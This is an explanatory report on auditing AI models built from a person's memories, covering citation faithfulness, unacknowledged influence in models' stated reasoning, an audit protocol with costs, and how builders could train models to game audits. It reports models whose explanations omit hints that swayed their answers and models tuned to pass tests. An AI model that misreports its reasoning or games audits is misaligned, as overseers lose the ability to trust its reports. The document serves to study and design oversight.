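When a personal model searches a store of memories, the software can log which passages it copies into the prompt. Suppose the log shows that it fetched a letter from Venice just before the model said that Parfit enjoyed photography. The model might have given the same answer without the letter. A log is better evidence that a memory did not influence an answer than that it did. If the software never fetched the letter, and the letter's contents were nowhere else in the system, the letter cannot have influenced the answer.

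Logs help trace mistakes. *Be careful, Karen* (Sadki, 2026) describes spending three hours building a model of Karen Watkins, the president of the board of Sadki's foundation. The model's first answer contained four false statements, including that a meeting had not happened. The system had searched some notes, a list of tasks and a few strategy documents, but had never opened the folder of meeting records that would have corrected it.

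Sadki later corrected a list of commitments in the record and asked one of the test questions again. The model's score for listening rose from 0.42 to 0.72. This is closer to a causal test, since nothing else had changed, but Sadki asked the question only once before the correction and once after. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to identical prompts, so some of the improvement may have been chance.

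### Citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. To look for unfaithful citations, they took short phrases from one model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents, where they added no information. When they asked the questions again, the model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases if the document was chosen at random, and in 57 percent if the model had previously treated it as relevant without citing it. The 57 percent figure measures how easily a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the abstract presents it as the highest share of unfaithful citations.

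Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to measuring the ordinary rate. They took answers that contained a number, such as a year, changed that number in all the retrieved passages and asked again. If the model still gave the original number, it had answered from its training. Six small open models did this in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of their classifiable answers. In the four larger ones, 89 to 100 percent of these answers still carried a citation.

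Abbas and colleagues also tested the usual citation check, a program that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from training. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't be the full explanation in their experiment, because the edited passages contradicted those answers and the program failed to detect the contradictions. But it does apply to ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would pass a citation that agrees with the answer.

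Citations also cover only what an answer contains, so they can't show when a memory has made the model leave something out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five AI assistants stored facts about a user, such as having an attached garage, and asked questions to which those facts mattered, such as where to put a generator. Adding one line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers made all five leave out critical information more often. In the worst case, the share of incomplete answers rose from 16 to 64 percent. Between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A patient's remark that she hated medical detail could affect a model of her in the same way.

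### Stated reasons

An auditor could also ask the model to explain its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier research on whether such explanations are accurate. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in only 25 percent of the cases where they had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

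Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which may be all that a user sees.

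The models acknowledged a hint least often, 35.5 percent of the time, when the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This could matter for personal models, since their records contain many earlier answers. But builders tell personal models to use those answers, which may make the models more likely to mention them.

These tests have limits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and can mention a hint that had no influence. Young asked each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have switched by chance.

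*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for considering a model's stated reasons. The researchers had other models predict how a model would answer a slightly different question, such as one about a similar heart patient of another age. Reading the model's explanation of its original answer removed 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors, depending on which of 18 models had written the explanation. However, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would go straight on because it avoided taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. An auditor can therefore reasonably use a model's stated reasons to decide which memories to test first, but still needs to run the tests.

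### Three levels of access

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the builder allows the auditor to change.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Compare the model's answers with the person's and measure how much they vary | Which memories affected an answer |
| Control of the personal record | Delete, edit, swap or insert a memory and measure the effect | What the model learned about the person in training |
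| Weights, training data and permission to retrain | Train the model with and without a memory, and alter its internal states | How the person's own answers depended on the experience |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always be able to question the system, because its answers are concrete evidence of how it behaves. That access may be enough to test the behavioural criterion. It is much less useful for testing the causal criterion, because the personal record is usually in a part of the prompt that only the builder can change. If an auditor instead tells a model of Parfit that he went to Rome every year, the answer will partly depend on whether the model accepts what a questioner tells it.

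An auditor could get around this by acting as a customer. The auditor could open two accounts for the same invented person, upload records that differ in a single entry, and compare the answers. This would test how the product uses memories, but not whether its model of a real person uses a particular memory.

An auditor who controls the record can test that directly, but has to find every copy of the memory, including those in summaries, captions and file names. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles. The model could therefore still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" when the passage itself now gave the year as 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the rates they had measured.

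Edits also have to be believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, one model kept its original answer 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent when they moved dates by more than a century. A larger model's answers pointed out the conflict and disputed the source in about a quarter of all cases. A model with general knowledge of Parfit might dispute letters from Rome in the same way, and its answers would then reveal little about how it normally uses his letters.

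The auditor must also be sure that the builder ran the altered record. A simple check is to insert an invented detail into the record and ask the model about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, based partly on how much auditors must take on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

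To audit a fine-tuned model, an auditor needs its weights, training documents and training procedure. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to the documents and procedure "outside-the-box" access. Looking inside the model without changing anything may add little. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI system predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve the predictions, and one tool's descriptions explicitly stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour. The researchers did not let the predicting system alter anything, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting the result. An auditor has no such restriction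 and should ask to run the experiment.

### A protocol

With control of the record, an audit could go like this:

1. The source person consents to the audit separately from consenting to the model.
2. The builder freezes the model version, the instructions, the search settings and the record. Young suspects that an unannounced update may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of hints, compared with 39 percent in the earlier study.
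3. The auditor chooses the memories and the questions. Some memories should be a random sample, and others can be ones that the logs or the model's explanations point to. Each memory needs questions that it should affect and questions that it should not.
4. The auditor records in advance which answers should change, in which direction and by how much. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if its frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 or fewer.
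5. The auditor asks each question many times with the record unchanged, with the memory deleted and with the memory edited, mixing the conditions in random order in case the service changes during the audit.
6. The auditor puts the same questions to the base model without a record, and to the system with another person's record.
7. Raters classify the answers without being told which condition produced them.
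8. The auditor publishes all the results, including those where a memory had no effect.

The controls in step 6 show how much of an answer's probability the person's record accounts for. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the answer that Parfit enjoyed photography. The system assigns it 0.65 with another philosopher's record, 0.75 with Parfit's record without the Venice letters, and 0.90 with his full record. His full record therefore raises the probability by 0.30 over the base model, but 0.05 of that increase also occurs with another philosopher's record. Adding the letters to the rest of his record accounts for 0.15. Without the controls, an auditor might attribute the whole 0.90 to the record.

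The auditor also needs a control for the length of the record. Cahyono added three irrelevant lines to the control group's memory for this purpose in one comparison.

Blinding the raters is hard because an answer that mentions Rome may reveal the edit. It helps to show raters only the question and the answer, and to ask them something narrow, such as which city the answer recommends. The auditor should also choose the rating method in advance. Young scored the same 10,276 responses in two ways and got acknowledgement rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent, so choosing between methods afterwards could shift the result by about 13 points.

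Publishing null results matters because a builder would prefer to advertise the successes. If six memories out of 50 affected the answers as expected, reporting only those six would misrepresent the system. A null result needs careful interpretation, since another entry in the record may support the same answer.

### What it would cost

An audit of 50 memories with 20 questions each, in three conditions and with 20 answers each time, needs 50 × 20 × 3 × 20 = 60,000 answers. If each prompt is about 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), enough for one of the interviews by Park and colleagues, and each answer is 100 tokens, the audit would use 540 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues give for Anthropic's Opus models, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that would cost $2,700 + $150 = $2,850. Young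 paid $48.99 for an AI judge to assess 10,276 responses. At that rate, judging 60,000 answers would cost about $286.

The auditor can collect about a third fewer answers because the unchanged record is the same whichever memory is being tested. The unchanged-record condition therefore needs only 20 × 20 = 400 answers, not 20,000. Collecting more than 400 would be wise, though, because a chance error in them would affect the results for all 50 memories.

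The bigger problem is precision. With 20 answers per condition and a probability near one half, an auditor has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if it is about 44 percentage points or more. Comparing the deletion and the edit with the unchanged record for 1,000 memory-question pairs also requires 2,000 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 100 of these would appear to show an effect even if no memory affected the answers.

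The auditor should therefore use the 60,000 answers to find the most promising pairs, then test those pairs again. Collecting 200 new answers with the memory and 200 without it for each of 40 pairs would take another 16,000 answers and would detect changes of about 14 points. For a fine-tuned model, nine training runs on the full record and nine without each of the 50 memories would take 459 runs, so an auditor would probably test far fewer memories.

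Staff time could easily cost more than the computing. Someone has to read the record, write a believable edit for each memory and decide what effect to expect. At half an hour per memory, 50 memories would take 25 hours.

### Builders who prepare for the test, and updates

A builder who knows the audit questions in advance can tune the model for them. Casper and colleagues warn that developers can change a model's outputs on test cases while its underlying flaws remain. In an audit of memories, a builder could train the model to change its answer whenever anyone edits a memory that looks relevant. The model would then pass every test of causal dependence while exaggerating the influence of each memory. Auditors would catch the crudest cases by asking questions that the edited memory should not affect, and others by making small edits that should barely matter, such as moving a trip from March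 to April.

The auditor should also keep the questions secret until the audit ends and write new ones for the next audit. Sadki's method shows the risk of not doing so. After every change to the model of Watkins, Sadki reruns the same ten questions and discards the change if any score falls. This prevents some damage, but over time it selects for a model that does well on those ten questions.

Personal models change often, as people add diary entries and builders switch to newer base models. According to Sadki, most commercial platforms adjust a model immediately after each correction. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new base model should void the whole audit of a personal model, because the new base model may use the same record differently. A new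 diary entry about Rome might affect only the findings on travel and photography. An auditor could repeat ten earlier comparisons, with 30 answers in each of two conditions, and would know that a new audit was necessary if the results had changed. This would take 600 answers, one percent of the full audit.

### Private records and source persons who have died

An auditor has to read the source person's letters and diaries to choose memories, and these also contain the secrets of other people who did not consent. The builder can reduce the exposure by having the auditor work on its premises and publish only the effects, with a neutral label such as "a trip abroad" for each memory. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for weights, in which auditors can run any process on a model but cannot copy it. That arrangement would protect the source person as well as the builder, since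 a fine-tuned model's weights may reveal parts of the letters.

Sadki summarises the standard of consent in the ethics literature on copies of living people. Consent must be specific to a purpose and revocable, and people must be able to have the copy deleted and to see and revise its sources. Sadki admits that the model of Watkins, which draws on private calls and correspondence, does not yet meet this standard. The right to revise the sources affects an audit. If a woman removes an embarrassing year from her diary, the auditor can test only the record that remains and should state in the report that she changed it.

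If the person has died, an auditor can still test whether the model depends on a particular memory, because that test requires only the model and the record. But a claim of causal resemblance would have to rest on dated documents.

Someone who expects to leave a model behind could make a later audit easier by consenting to it in advance, naming a person to supervise it, and leaving that person a sealed set of answers that the builder never sees. They could also answer some of the questions both before and after important events, so that the auditor can compare the answers. None of this is possible for people who died before such models existed.

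### What existing rules ask for

Since 2 August 2026, as Sadki notes, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels on synthetic audio, video and images of real people. It also requires disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest if nobody reviewed it before publication. A mother can learn from a label that a machine produced her son's voice, but not whether the answer draws on anything he wrote.

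Casper and colleagues mention two rules that come closer to requiring a builder to change a memory and measure the effect, though they do not by themselves require it. In the EU, people harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation. In a report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also asks that an explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output. An explanation that credited the Venice letters would violate this principle if the letters had played no part in the answer.

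Brundage and colleagues call the standards for how AI companies work with outside assessors "nascent", and report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Their proposals concern the safety and security of the most capable AI systems, so they would not cover a small company that sells griefbots built on another company's model. The usual benchmarks do not fill this gap because, as Li, Wu and colleagues complained in 2025, they rarely test how a simulated person responds to an intervention.

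Buyers could require an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, and a hospital could do the same before buying a system to predict what patients want. The contract would have to give the auditor control of the patients' records within the system, because questions and answers alone would not show which memories a prediction depended on.
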